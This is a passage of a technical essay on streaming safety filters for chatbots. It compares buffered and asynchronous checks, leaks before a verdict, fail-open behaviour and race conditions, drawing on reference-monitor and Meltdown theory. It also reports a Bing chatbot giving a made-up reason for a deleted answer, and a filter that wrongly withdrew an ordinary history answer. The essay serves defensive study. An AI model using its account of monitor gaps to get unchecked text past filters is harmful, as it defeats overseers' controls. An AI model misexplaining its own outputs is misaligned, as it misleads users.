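If "uncertain" counts as a flag, SentGuard flagged an average of about 80% of unsafe answers at the first sentence and 90.5% by the second, across five sets. With the buffer, users would receive nothing from answers flagged at the first sentence and at most one short sentence from those flagged at the second. SentGuard flagged the remaining 9.5% later or not at all. On the same basis, it wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe answers at some point, with rates from 4.5% to 15.2% on the different sets.

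Much of this early detection comes from training on unfinished answers. Yu and colleagues cut unsafe answers off shortly before and after the first unsafe sentence, so that SentGuard could learn where the label should change. On one test set, a version trained only on complete conversations flagged 54% of unsafe answers at the first sentence. Adding the unfinished answers raised this to 83%. A service with a waiting buffer would show the user nothing from those additional flagged answers.

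Yu and colleagues suggest that the "uncertain" label could lead to either an early stop or further monitoring. A service could also keep an uncertain sentence in the buffer until the next one makes its meaning clearer. The user would notice a brief pause, but the service would not have to choose between ending a harmless answer and sending a harmful sentence.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the buffer does not prevent all exposure, because when a later sentence reveals a problem, the service cannot withdraw the sentences it has already released.

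### Holding the whole answer

Assuncao (2026), in *Hold-Then-Release Safety-Gated Streaming with Dual-Lane Classification and Abuse-Sample Harvesting*, describes a design that avoids this problem by holding back all unchecked text. The paper is a defensive publication, which discloses an idea publicly to make it harder for anyone else to patent. The design is for chatbots that anyone can use without logging in, such as the "ask a question" box on a company's website.

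The service holds the model's streamed answer in memory until it is complete, then runs two filters on it in parallel: a search for fixed patterns of characters and a trained classifier. If the answer passes, the service replays it to the user in the same small pieces the model produced. Assuncao promises that a blocked answer leaks "exactly zero tokens" and that an allowed one looks the same as ordinary streaming.

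A replayed answer would look like a streamed one only once it started. The invented model's answer would begin after 12.8 seconds instead of half a second, because the service must check the whole answer before replaying any of it. A blocked answer would also use as much computation as an allowed one, whereas SentGuard can stop the model partway through.

The zero-token promise covers only answers that the service blocks. The combined verdict can be "block", "pass" or "flag and proceed", and under "flag and proceed" the user still receives the answer. Assuncao also describes all the safety components as "soft-fail", which presumably means that the chatbot keeps working when one of them breaks down. If so, a broken classifier could let an unchecked answer reach the user, even though the system is meant to check every answer. A separate emergency switch can shut down the whole chatbot.

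### Starting the answer before the prompt check ends

NVIDIA's screening software has an experimental feature, speculative generation, that also holds the whole answer but lets the model start writing sooner. Normally, the software checks the prompt first and calls the model only if the prompt passes. NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation* explains that the feature starts the prompt check and the model together. If the check finds the prompt unsafe while the model is still writing, the software cancels the answer. If the model finishes first, the software holds the answer until the prompt verdict arrives. If the prompt passes, the answer goes through the output check before the user receives any of it.

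This saves time when the prompt is safe and wastes computation when it is not. In NVIDIA's example, 2% of requests are unsafe, so the other 98% benefit. The time saved is at most the length of the prompt check. If each check takes 0.3 seconds, the invented model's 600-token answer arrives after 12.8 seconds instead of 13.1, and a 25-token answer after 1.3 seconds instead of 1.6, so the shorter answer's wait falls by a much larger proportion.

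The feature does not work with streaming. If an application requests a streamed answer, the software issues a warning and runs the prompt check first, as usual. For long answers, streaming shows the user text much sooner. With a prompt check followed by blocking checks on 50-token chunks, the user would see the first words after 2.1 seconds. The speculative version would save 0.3 seconds at the beginning but make the user wait 12.8 seconds for any text.

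Because the output check always runs before the user receives an answer, nobody will see an unchecked response. NVIDIA concludes from this that "no unsafe responses will be seen", but the check can miss some. Suppose 20,000 of a million requests are unsafe. If the prompt check catches 90% of these, 2,000 go through. If the model answers all of them harmfully and the output check catches 90% of the answers, 200 unsafe responses still reach users. The number could well be higher, because the two checks may make the same mistakes. NVIDIA's sample configuration uses one safety model for both, so if the model fails to recognize a subject in a prompt, it may also miss it in the answer.

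### Discarding a draft and trying again

Holding text also gives a service more options after a bad verdict. If the user has not seen the text, the service can throw it away and have the model write something else. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSpec*, use this in a system based on speculative decoding. In speculative decoding, a small model quickly drafts some text and a large model checks it, which takes less time than having the large model write everything. The large model normally checks only whether the draft is good enough, and SafeSpec adds a safety check:

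1. The small model drafts the next segment of the answer.
2. The large model reads the draft and rates its quality from 0 to 9. A small classifier uses the large model's internal state to give the text a safety score from 0 to 1.
3. If the safety score is at least 0.4 and the quality score is 9, the system accepts the draft. If the text is safe but scores lower on quality, the large model rewrites it.
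4. If the safety score is below 0.4, the system discards the draft and inserts an instruction to consider whether the text is harmful. The small model then writes 20 alternatives, and the system keeps the one with the highest safety score.

The extra drafts help because a disguised harmful request makes a safe continuation unlikely but rarely impossible. If each draft has a probability *p* of being safe, the probability that at least one of *K* drafts is safe is

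1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

The chance that at least one of 20 drafts is safe is 33% when *p* is 0.02 and 88% when *p* is 0.1. The inserted instruction is meant to increase *p*.

Xu and colleagues tested SafeSpec with seven published ways of disguising harmful requests and with a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The results below are for a 32-billion-parameter model.

| Response to a low safety score | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
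|---|---|---|
| no safety check | 65% | 1% |
| refuse immediately | 1% | 73% |
| discard, insert the instruction, write one alternative | 27% | 8% |
| discard, write 20 alternatives without the instruction | 44% | 6% |
| discard, insert the instruction, write 20 alternatives | 7% | 10% |

The safety classifier is unreliable, since a service that refused at its first alarm would refuse almost three-quarters of these harmless requests. SafeSpec reduces the damage from false alarms by trying again instead of refusing. But it also lets 7% of the disguised requests succeed, compared with 1% when the system refuses immediately. One possible reason is that SafeSpec keeps the safest of the 20 alternatives, which may still be unsafe.

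SafeSpec ran 2.06 times as fast as the large model alone on ordinary maths and science questions. The speculative decoding method it builds on, which has no safety check, ran 2.14 times as fast. The check therefore slows generation only slightly when there are few alarms.

Xu and colleagues measured complete answers and total running time, not what a user would receive from a stream. A service could release each segment once SafeSpec had accepted it. It would then have the same weakness as SentGuard's buffer, because SafeSpec can discard the current draft but cannot take back segments the user has already received.

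### Blocking some categories and removing others

A service can handle different kinds of disallowed text differently. *Synchronous and asynchronous content filtering* (Lin, 2026), a patent owned by the software company Salesforce, describes a system that holds text for some checks and removes it after others. The patent does not show that Salesforce uses the system.

In this system, each kind of unwanted content has its own detector, which checks text after collecting a set number of tokens. A profanity detector might need five tokens, and a detector of factual errors might need 20. The service or its customer decides which detectors must pass the text before the user sees it. The other detectors check the text after it appears on the user's screen and can have it removed. When the answer is complete, the system can run all of it through the detectors again and replace it with a corrected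 version. Meanwhile, it may grey out buttons or display a notice that it is revising the answer.

The user sees no text until the slowest blocking detector has finished. At 50 tokens a second, the model takes 0.4 seconds to write the 20 tokens that the factual detector needs, but 0.1 seconds to write the five that would be enough without it. If the factual detector moved to the later stage, the first words would appear 0.3 seconds sooner, plus any difference in the detectors' running times. However, the user might read a false statement before it was removed.

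Whether taking back text is acceptable depends on how the text causes harm. In Lin's example, a user never wants to see hate speech but can tolerate some profanity, so the system blocks hate speech before release and removes profanity afterwards. A correction can also repair much of the damage from a factual error. The patent suggests that users could create their own detectors, for instance for film spoilers, but removing a spoiler doesn't help someone who has already read it. The same applies to a home address or a dangerous instruction, because a reader can use it after seeing it once.

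### Instructions to remove text

Some companies tell developers to prepare to remove text already shown. Microsoft makes developers who use its asynchronous filter responsible for redacting flagged text, and recommends the default mode for applications that cannot do this.

Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* describes two ways of dividing an answer for checking. The application can send each new batch of characters once, or it can use a sliding window that includes some earlier text, for example by checking the latest 200 characters every time the model writes another 50. If the check finds nothing, the application shows the text. If it finds a threat, the application should stop the model and "revoke" any harmful content already on the screen, or replace it with a prepared response.

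Alibaba Cloud also describes the check as taking place before the user sees the text. A service that checks each piece of text before showing it may still need a way to remove it afterward, because a later check, especially one that includes more context, can flag text that an earlier one passed.

### Answers that disappeared

The public first saw chatbots remove their own answers soon after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. Semafor's *Microsoft’s new AI didn’t want to talk about the Holocaust* (2023) describes a reporter asking it what the Holocaust was. In one window, the chatbot declined to discuss it. In another, it began to answer, but then the text disappeared and a refusal replaced it.

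When the reporter asked why the answer had disappeared, the chatbot wrote that the subject might be too upsetting. Microsoft told Semafor that a second AI, which checked everything the chatbot wrote, had deleted the answer. The chatbot's explanation therefore probably had nothing to do with the deletion. Users cannot rely on the model that wrote an answer to explain why it disappeared.

The question was an ordinary one about history, so the deletion was probably a false alarm. Removing text after showing it lets the people affected see a filter's mistakes. If the service had held the answer until the verdict, the reporter would have seen only a refusal and could not have known that the model had started to answer.

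DeepSeek's chatbot did the same on political subjects in January 2025. *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (Meyer, 2025) reports that it began to describe the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then deleted the text and suggested talking about something else. It also wrote several paragraphs about the treatment of the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang before replacing them with the same message. A smaller DeepSeek model running on a laptop answered questions on both subjects. This suggests that the online service had an additional filter, although the smaller model was built on Qwen or Llama, which could also explain the difference.

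Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, recorded how much text DeepSeek showed before deleting it. In English, DeepSeek wrote 662 words on whether Taiwan is a sovereign state and deleted them seconds later. It deleted a 677-word answer about camps in Xinjiang after two seconds, and an 800-word answer about Tibet within two seconds. When Li asked about Tiananmen, it stopped soon after starting. The long answers are consistent with a check that runs on the finished text, but the early stop suggests that a check also ran while the answer was being generated.

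If a service deletes an answer two seconds after completing it, the user has had much longer than two seconds to read it. The invented model would take almost 18 seconds to write 662 words. Someone who reads four words a second and starts immediately would read about 80 words before the text disappeared. They would miss most of the answer, but their device would have received all of it. Li's article quotes from the deleted answers about Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tibet, so those passages reached a much larger audience despite DeepSeek's deletions.

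*Race Condition Attacks against LLMs* (Schneier, 2024) relays a report that Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT also withdrew answers on sensitive topics after showing the first few lines.

### What Chinese rules require

DeepSeek is a Chinese company, and China has regulated public AI services since August 2023. Article 14 of the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers that discover illegal content to promptly take measures such as "stopping generation, stopping transmission, and removal" (unofficial English translation). They must also correct the problem, for example by further training the model, and report it to the authorities.

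Of the listed actions, stopping generation applies while the model is still writing, stopping transmission applies before the text reaches the user, and removal applies afterwards. The duty begins when the provider discovers the content, and Article 14 does not require a check before release. Read on its own, Article 14 would allow a service to show an answer and remove it promptly after a bad verdict.

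Other articles make it riskier to show text first and remove it later. Article 4 requires services to comply with bans on several kinds of content, including incitement to separatism or subversion and "fake and harmful information". Article 9 makes providers responsible as producers of the content. A provider that removes a banned answer after two seconds may have met its duty to act promptly, but it has already produced and shown the answer. The measures do not specify whether prompt removal reduces that responsibility.

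### When there is no screen to clear

Removal works best when the company that runs the filter also controls the app that displays the answer, as Microsoft did with Bing and DeepSeek does with its own app. A company that only supplies a model to other developers has to rely on their applications to remove the text. If the application passes the answer directly to another program, that program may act on it before the verdict arrives, for example by running a harmful command, and deleting the text afterward does not undo the effects.

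Speech poses a similar problem. An application that reads answers aloud can stop the audio or play an apology, but it has no text to delete, so it can keep a flagged sentence from the listener only by holding it until the check finishes. SentGuard works only with text. Yu and colleagues note that generated audio may have no clear sentence boundaries, so a service that generates speech directly would need another way to decide how much to hold for each check.

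## Whether an output filter is an authorization check

When a system holds text until a filter approves it, the filter's verdict acts as permission to show the text to the user. That fits the broad sense in which He and colleagues use "authorization". Older work on computer security sets stricter requirements.

### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Locked rooms and protected telephone lines could keep outsiders away, but they could not stop a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) found that commercial systems could not withstand such a user, because their designers had built the controls to contain accidents.

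The study proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use data, a program or a device with a list of what that user may do. The list can take the form of a table with a row for each user, a column for each file, and entries such as "read" or "write". The hardware and software that carry out the comparison must meet three requirements:

- nobody can tamper with them;
- the system always invokes them;
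- they are small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A user who could alter the mechanism could switch it off. Programs that can skip it become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements. Without complete testing, nobody can know that the mechanism always gives the right result.

Anderson applied these requirements to the HIS 635 computer. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs relied on the operating system for tasks such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. The computer therefore did not always invoke its check. Counting the operating system as part of the check did not help, because it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely. Testers had also broken into the operating system several times.

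In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) turned the "always invoked" requirement into a principle they called complete mediation. It requires the system to check every access to every object, even during startup, failure recovery and shutdown. They were sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless it finds a reason to allow it.

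Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that violates one needs careful review, which may find that the violation does not matter. Many real systems violate them. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that complete mediation had "failed to thrive", while other principles from the same list had become standard practice. An output filter that falls short of the principles is therefore in the same position as many ordinary access controls.

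### Measuring filters against the requirements

It helps to separate the classifier, which judges the text, from the gate, the code that releases or withholds text according to the verdict.

| Requirement | Blocking check | Asynchronous check |
|---|---|---|
| Always invoked before release | yes, if all text goes through the gate and the gate stays shut without a verdict | no, because the text under examination has already gone |
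| Tamper-proof | users cannot edit the filter, but they influence the text it reads | the same |
| Small enough to verify | the gate is, the classifier is not | the same |
| Refuses by default | yes, if the gate opens only on "allowed" | no, because text flows until a verdict stops it |

An asynchronous filter may not meet the requirement in the table's first row even if it examines every word of every answer. A reference monitor is meant to limit programs to the accesses they are entitled to, and a result that arrives after an access cannot limit that access.

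An asynchronous filter more closely resembles what Saltzer and Schroeder call compromise recording, in which a mechanism reliably records that information has got out instead of preventing the loss. In their example, an army that learns the enemy has seen its tactical plan can draw up another, which makes the stolen copy useless. A late verdict would help in the same way if a chatbot revealed a password, because the owner could change it. It would not help if the chatbot revealed instructions for a weapon, because nobody could make the leaked copy useless.

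A blocking check has to cover every route to the user. Microsoft does not apply its content filter to audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. If a developer shows Whisper's transcripts next to a chatbot's answers, only the answers have been filtered. Approved customers can also choose an "annotate only" setting, in which the classifiers still label the text but the service blocks nothing. A classifier is therefore an authorization check only where all text bound for the user passes through it and the service blocks what it flags.

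Streaming also depends on remembered results, because the service releases the opening of an answer before a later sentence can change what it means. Saltzer and Schroeder say a system should update its remembered results whenever the authority changes, but an update can't recall text that has already been sent. They describe a similar problem when the owner of a file withdraws permission while someone is using it. Letting the person finish may expose sensitive data, while cutting them off immediately may severely disrupt their work. A service that receives a bad verdict halfway through an answer must also choose between letting it finish and cutting it off.

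No current classifier is small in Anderson's sense. The StreamGuard version in the earlier comparison has 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A count of parameters can't be compared directly with a count of instructions, but nobody can inspect the parameters and establish what the classifier will do with every possible text. Developers test it on samples instead. Anderson was unimpressed by a similar method, in which teams of experts tried to break into a system. Such a team can find flaws, but finding none doesn't show that the system is secure.

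The gate, by contrast, has to hold a piece of text, request a verdict, and release the text only if the verdict is "allowed". That could take a few dozen lines of code, which engineers could check completely.

### When no verdict arrives

A gate also needs a rule for when the classifier breaks down or takes too long. It can fail closed, refusing access like a bank vault that stays locked in a power cut, or fail open, allowing access like an electrically locked fire exit that unlocks so that people can get out.

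Microsoft's filter fails open when it is down or too slow. Microsoft tells developers in its guide that "your request will still complete without content filtering". The wording is the same in Microsoft's October 2024 copy and a copy saved in November 2025, so the behaviour was not a short-lived feature of an early version.

In the sample response, the request returns a success code and the answer ends for an ordinary reason. The only sign of trouble is an error in the filter results, with the message "The contents are not filtered". Saltzer and Schroeder warned that this kind of failure, in which a mechanism wrongly allows access, may go unnoticed in normal use, whereas wrongly refusing access soon attracts complaints.

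Microsoft leaves it to developers to make their applications fail closed. In the sample, the complete answer and the error arrive in the same response, so an application can check for an error before it shows any text. If it finds one, it can resend the request or display an apology.

Failing open keeps the service running. In the earlier example of a million answers, the classifier missed 50 of the 1,000 disallowed ones. If the filter also fails on one answer in 1,000, at random, failing open sends out 1,000 answers unchecked, of which about one is disallowed. This raises the number of leaked answers from 50 to about 51. Failing closed would stop that one answer but also withhold about 999 harmless ones.

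However, the filter's failures often happen close together in time. If the filter is down for an hour, a service that fails open sends every answer unfiltered for that hour, including disallowed answers, 95% of which the filter would normally have caught. That may be tolerable if the filter screens for profanity or song lyrics, but a service that screens for biological weapons instructions would have good reason to stop answering until the filter recovers.

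A blocking check is also weaker if the service waits only a set time and then releases the text without a verdict. When the check takes longer than that, release no longer has a security dependency on the verdict.

### What a filter can enforce by stopping the stream

Even a filter that never made a mistake could not enforce every rule about an answer. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and can only stop the program before a forbidden one. Such a rule has to meet three conditions:

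- The monitor can judge each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run breaks the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Let P(*r*) be true if the run *r* obeys the rule. The condition about later steps is that if P(*r*) is false for a finite run *r*, P(*r* + *s*) is false for every continuation *s*. This condition is necessary because the monitor has no access to later steps. The program might stop at any moment, so everything it has done so far must be acceptable as a final result. The same applies to a streamed answer, which may end early because the model stops or the user loses the connection.

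Rules that meet all three conditions are called safety properties. The term predates the field of AI safety and means only that some specified bad thing never happens. Access control is a safety property because an illegal read is a violation as soon as the program attempts it. Microsoft's limit of 11 words from a song is also one, because the twelfth word breaks the limit and no later word can undo that. A filter that checked every word before release could enforce this limit exactly.

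By contrast, a rule that every user must eventually get an answer is not a safety property. However long a user has waited, the answer might still come, so the monitor can never detect a violation.

Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. It cannot enforce all of them, because it must also be able to stop the violation. For example, if a rule limits how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource, the monitor can recognize a violation but cannot prevent it, because it cannot stop time from passing. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it exceeds the limit.

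Basin and colleagues (2012) built this limitation into the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A filter can prevent the release of text that is still in the service's memory. With an asynchronous check, the filter can only observe the release of the text it is examining, so it cannot enforce the rule "never send disallowed text", even with a perfect classifier.

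An asynchronous filter could enforce a weaker rule, such as "never send more than 1,000 characters that the filter has not cleared". The service would count the uncleared characters and pause the stream at the limit until the next verdict. Azure's promise to signal a violation within about 1,000 characters would be such a rule if the service always paused when a verdict was overdue. But no filter could guarantee that disallowed text disappears from the screen within two seconds, because pausing the stream does not extend the deadline, and the user's connection may fail before the instruction to delete the text arrives.

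### What a filter can enforce by holding text

Suppose a health chatbot has the rule that any answer stating the dose of a medicine must also warn against exceeding it. Its answers contain up to three sentences: a greeting (G), a dose (D) and a warning (W). G alone obeys the rule, as does G D W, but G D breaks it. The rule is not a safety property, because adding W to G D repairs the violation.

A filter that can only stop the stream must either block D or let it through before the model has written W. If it blocks D, nobody ever receives a dose, even when the warning was about to follow. If it lets D through, the model may finish without writing W. Schneider points out that a monitor can always enforce a rule by enforcing a stricter one, but the stricter rule may forbid acceptable runs. For example, a filter that blocks every answer stops all the bad ones but also stops the acceptable ones.

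Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Edit automata*, studied monitors with more power. An edit automaton can suppress a step that the program attempts, and it can insert steps of its own. By suppressing a step and inserting it again later, it can hold output until it is clear whether the output is acceptable. This lets it enforce some rules that are not safety properties, including the one about doses:

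| The model writes | Filter that stops at D | Filter that lets D through | Filter that holds D until W arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | G | G | G |
| G D W | G | G D W | G D W |
| G D | G | G D | G |

Only the last filter passes every good answer unchanged and never leaves the user with a bad one. It should send D and W in a single message, so that a lost connection cannot separate them. It could also add a standard warning if the model left one out.

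How much such a filter can enforce depends on how much text it holds. SentGuard's buffer normally releases each sentence as soon as it passes. If the warning usually comes right after the dose, the buffer could hold the dose for one more sentence. If the warning may come at the end of a long answer, the filter has to hold everything from the dose onward, and the user waits almost as long as with Assuncao's design, which holds the whole answer.

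An asynchronous filter cannot suppress a dose that the system has already sent, but it can insert a warning afterwards, which repairs the answer if the user is still reading. Insertion alone therefore helps with rules that later text can satisfy, such as a requirement to add a source or a correction. It does not help if the answer has disclosed a home address, because no later sentence makes the disclosure acceptable.

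Both theories assume that the monitor can recognize the steps the rule is about. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor enforces this only if its test for "send" covers every way of sending a message, including any "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. Likewise, the filter has to recognize a dose whether the chatbot states it in figures, in words, in another language or as "twice what you took yesterday".

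A blocking filter ensures that the service never releases text the classifier has flagged, as long as the gate works and fails closed. But it enforces the company's policy only as well as the classifier's verdicts match that policy.

### A recorded permission and an estimate

The main reason not to call an output filter an authorization check is that the filter has no earlier decision to look up. A processor's permission bit records a decision that the operating system has already made. Saltzer and Schroeder define "authorize" as granting someone access to certain information, and they picture a guard at a door who compares something the guard knows with something the visitor has. Nobody has recorded in advance whether a newly written sentence is acceptable, so a classifier has to estimate the answer from the sentence itself. It can block an acceptable sentence or pass an unacceptable one.

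The estimate can also vary with factors irrelevant to the policy. Microsoft trained and tested its four main text classifiers on eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others. The same threat might therefore get different verdicts in German and Finnish, whereas a permission bit does not depend on the language of the data it protects.

A classifier's mistakes are also harder to correct than mistakes in file permissions. If an administrator gives the wrong person access to a file, someone can change the entry, and every later check will use the corrected one. A classifier has no such entry to change, so its developers can only retrain it or move the threshold, and either change may alter its verdicts on other texts.

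Security systems already control access by estimate. A spam filter scores an incoming message and keeps it out of the inbox if the score is too high, although nobody has recorded whether that message is spam. A malware scanner can stop a program from opening because it resembles known malicious code. Both sometimes block harmless items and let harmful ones through, yet people still rely on them. When a spam filter blocks a legitimate message, the recipient can retrieve it from the spam folder, but a chatbot that withholds an answer usually gives the user no way to appeal.

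Access that depends on content is also an old idea. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a file that lets a user see only salaries under $15,000, although they otherwise leave the subject out of their tutorial. The system has to read each salary to decide whether to release it, much as a filter has to read the answer. But unlike comparing a salary with $15,000, judging whether a paragraph amounts to harassment doesn't give an exact result.

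Ordinary authorization also depends on uncertain evidence at an earlier stage. The permission list may be exact, but the system must first identify the user, and Anderson assumed that it always could. Most systems use passwords, and a correct password is good evidence that the right person is present, but someone else may have guessed or stolen it. Saltzer and Schroeder calculate that there are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. A computer that could try a million a second would get through them all in under half a second.

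A password's resistance to guessing is easy to calculate and to improve. A computer that makes a million guesses per second would need about 58 hours to try every password of eight lowercase letters, and each added letter multiplies that time by 26. Developers can't do a similar calculation for a classifier, because its error rate on test samples does not show how it will perform against someone who is looking for its mistakes. They also can't expect to remove every mistake. Glukhov and colleagues (2023) argued that no program can correctly decide, for every possible output, whether its meaning is permissible. Ball and colleagues (2025) showed, under certain cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no filter using much less computation than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Both results concern the worst case, so they rule out a perfect filter but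 not one that catches most disallowed answers.

An output filter that blocks and fails closed can be called an authorization check, provided that "authorized" means only that the classifier has passed the text, not that the text complies with the company's policy.

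## Where the comparison with processors holds and where it fails

If a verdict counts as an authorization in this limited sense, the other steps He and colleagues describe in a processor attack also have rough counterparts in streaming.

| Step | In a processor | In a streaming service |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | the permission check finishes | the classifier returns its verdict |
| Access | the processor reads the secret | the model generates the text |
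| Use | later instructions compute an address from the secret | the model bases its next tokens on the text |
| Send | a read at that address changes the cache | the service releases the text |
| Receive | the attacker times memory reads | the user reads the text |
| Discarding | the processor drops the forbidden results | the application retracts the text |

### The missing arrow

A processor can check a permission before or after it reads the data. A classifier can't judge text until the model has written it, so in a graph of streaming, an arrow runs from generation to the verdict. Another runs from generation to release, and a third from release to reading. These arrows allow three valid orderings:

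| Valid ordering | If the text is disallowed | Possible with a blocking check? |
|---|---|---|
| generation, verdict, release, reading | the service withholds it | yes |
| generation, release, verdict, reading | it has left the service, but the application can still hide it | no |
| generation, release, reading, verdict | the user has already read it | no |

In this graph of an asynchronous check, no path connects the verdict and the release, so by the theorem of He and colleagues the two are in a race. A blocking check adds an arrow from the verdict to the release, so the verdict must come before the release. That arrow is a security dependency, like the one that makes a processor's send wait for the authorization.

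Some services always release text before checking it, as NeMo Guardrails does in its default streaming mode, so there is no race between the release and the check. The configuration guide describes sending the user whole chunks, while one account by NVIDIA describes sending tokens as the model writes them. In both cases, the check on a chunk starts too late to stop it. The user therefore always receives the chunk being checked, whereas a Meltdown attacker may lose the race and get a zero instead of the secret byte.

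The processor defences also have counterparts in streaming. "No access" would mean generating nothing until the check is complete, which is possible only if the check is on the prompt. "No use" would mean pausing the model until the classifier has cleared its latest sentence, and "no send" would mean holding that sentence while the model writes the next one. In the simulation by Yu and colleagues, pausing took far more time than holding. In a processor, "no use" blocks every channel at once, but pausing the model is no more secure than holding the sentence, provided that all text bound for the user passes through the gate.

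### Speed, delay and cost

Processors and streaming services both save time by proceeding before a check finishes. OpenAI labels the streaming mode of its Guardrails library "fast but less safe". Processors and streaming services also both rely on most checks passing. If one answer in 1,000 is disallowed, a service that treats every answer as allowed is right 99.9% of the time.

In both cases, a slower check leaves more time for a leak. While a processor waits for a permission check, it can run more of the attacker's instructions. Kavumba and colleagues give a formula for the equivalent in streaming. They divide the time the classifier needs for a verdict by the time the model needs for a token, and call the result ρ. The number of further tokens that go out before the verdict is, on average,

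max(0, ⌈ρ⌉ − 1)

where ⌈ρ⌉ is ρ rounded up to a whole number. If a verdict takes 50 milliseconds and the model writes a token every 20, ρ is 2.5 and two more tokens go out. If ρ is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token and none do.

The fix is also the same in principle, but it adds much less delay in streaming. Fences slowed processors by up to 199% in simulations. In Yu and colleagues' simulation, holding sentences added 36 milliseconds, which would increase the time to write a 160-token answer by about 1% if the model wrote 50 tokens a second. A simple check can add even less delay. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, tested software that looks for fixed patterns of characters before each piece of text goes out. It took a median of 30.2 milliseconds to check 16,384 characters in pieces of 64, or about a tenth of a millisecond per piece. The user still has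 to wait for the first piece to fill up.

Some processor designs reduce the slowdown by delaying only the use of memory that a programmer has marked as secret. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to video. Its generator produces an 81-frame clip, about five seconds long, and releases it in short chunks. A score that takes little compute, calculated inside the generator, determines which chunks a slower and more accurate video model examines before viewers see them.

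With no defence, clips made from unsafe prompts showed viewers an average of 46.25 harmful frames. When the video model examined every chunk, the average was 0.91. When it examined only the chunks picked out by the lightweight score, the average was 2.35, and the video model examined only a fifteenth as many frames of harmless clips. Applying the same effort to randomly chosen chunks left 37.20 harmful frames. A programmer knows in advance which memory holds a secret, but the lightweight score only estimates which chunks are dangerous and misses some.

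### How the material gets out

Meltdown needs a side channel because the processor never gives the program the forbidden byte directly. A streaming service sends disallowed text through its ordinary output, so the user receives it word for word without having to prepare or measure anything, or even intending to receive it.

This makes the streaming fault easier to exploit but also easier to repair. A processor has many kinds of hidden state that an attacker might measure, and blocking one leaves the others exposed. A streaming service can block text at a single point before it reaches the user.

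Streamed AI traffic has side channels, and an eavesdropper may learn something about what a user asked from the timing of the data. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) distinguishes this kind of leak from a change in the safety of the answers. Waiting for the safety verdict would not prevent the leak.

### What each system can take back

A processor keeps its results provisional until it commits them. *dfence* (2026), for example, tests a defence against Spectre on Proteus, a processor that writes results to memory only when it commits them.

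By the time an asynchronous check flags the text, the service has already delivered it. Frost describes streaming as an "irreversible sequence of release decisions".

Stopping the output also leaves the generated content in the model's context. Cao and colleagues say that their video generator carries information from earlier chunks forward, so a harmful chunk pulls later ones towards the same content even if the system changes the prompt. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase a refused turn before they continue a conversation. These leftovers resemble the data that a discarded processor instruction leaves in the cache, but they influence what the model or the service does next, while the cached data lets an attacker infer a secret.

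### Verdicts that change

When a processor starts to read, the permission bit already determines whether the read is allowed. But a safety verdict on partial text can change as the model writes more, even when the rule is exact and the software applies it perfectly. Frost gives the example of a rule that looks for the whole word "cat". The rule matches text that ends in "cat", but if the next letter is "s", the word becomes "cats" and the rule no longer matches.

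Frost's software treats such a match as provisional. Each of its rules has two patterns and forbids text that contains both. If the first pattern matches only provisionally, the software releases the text and drops the match if the next letter undoes it. But if a provisional match completes the pair, the software has to decide on the text it has, so it withholds that piece and ends the stream, even though one more letter might have made the text acceptable.

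Classifiers have the same problem with meaning, and Wang and colleagues blame it for both wrongful refusals and missed harm. Harmful answers also tend to begin harmlessly. *Kelp* (2025), which presents another streaming classifier, used a language model to find the first harmful word in each harmful answer. That word was among the first ten in only 1.25% of the answers. This is compatible with the timing test in which the first sentence was usually the unsafe one, because a sentence can run well past its tenth word.

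### A secret that does not exist yet

Meltdown reads stored data that has a known owner and a location in memory. Finding that location is a preliminary step of the attack, according to He and colleagues. KAISER could therefore protect the kernel's data by unmapping nearly all of it while user programs run.

A disallowed answer isn't stored anywhere before the model writes it, so a service can't do the same. The nearest equivalent is to change the model so that it can't produce the material. Cao and colleagues mention methods that try to remove an unwanted concept from a video generator's parameters. Erasing a concept removes it for everyone who uses the model, though, whereas KAISER leaves the kernel's data intact for the programs that need it.

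The two kinds of leak can also harm different people. Meltdown harms the owner of the stolen data. A streamed answer may harm the person reading it, such as a child who sees violent text, or someone outside the conversation, such as a person the reader then attacks. The comparison fits better when the chatbot has access to private records. If it starts to reveal a customer's address, the text copies a stored secret that belongs to someone, and a permission system could have kept the record from the model.

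### Does fixing the order stop the leak?

If streamed answers leaked for the same reason as Meltdown, making the release wait for the verdict would stop the leakage, and for exact rules it does. Frost ran the pattern-matching software on 101,653 test cases, in which texts arrived in pieces of varying size. At every release point, the software made the same decision as a program that rescanned the whole text, so it withheld every piece that completed a forbidden pair of patterns. It still released the piece with the first pattern of the pair, which the rule allowed. Frost presents this as evidence that the software follows its policy, not that the policy covers everything harmful.

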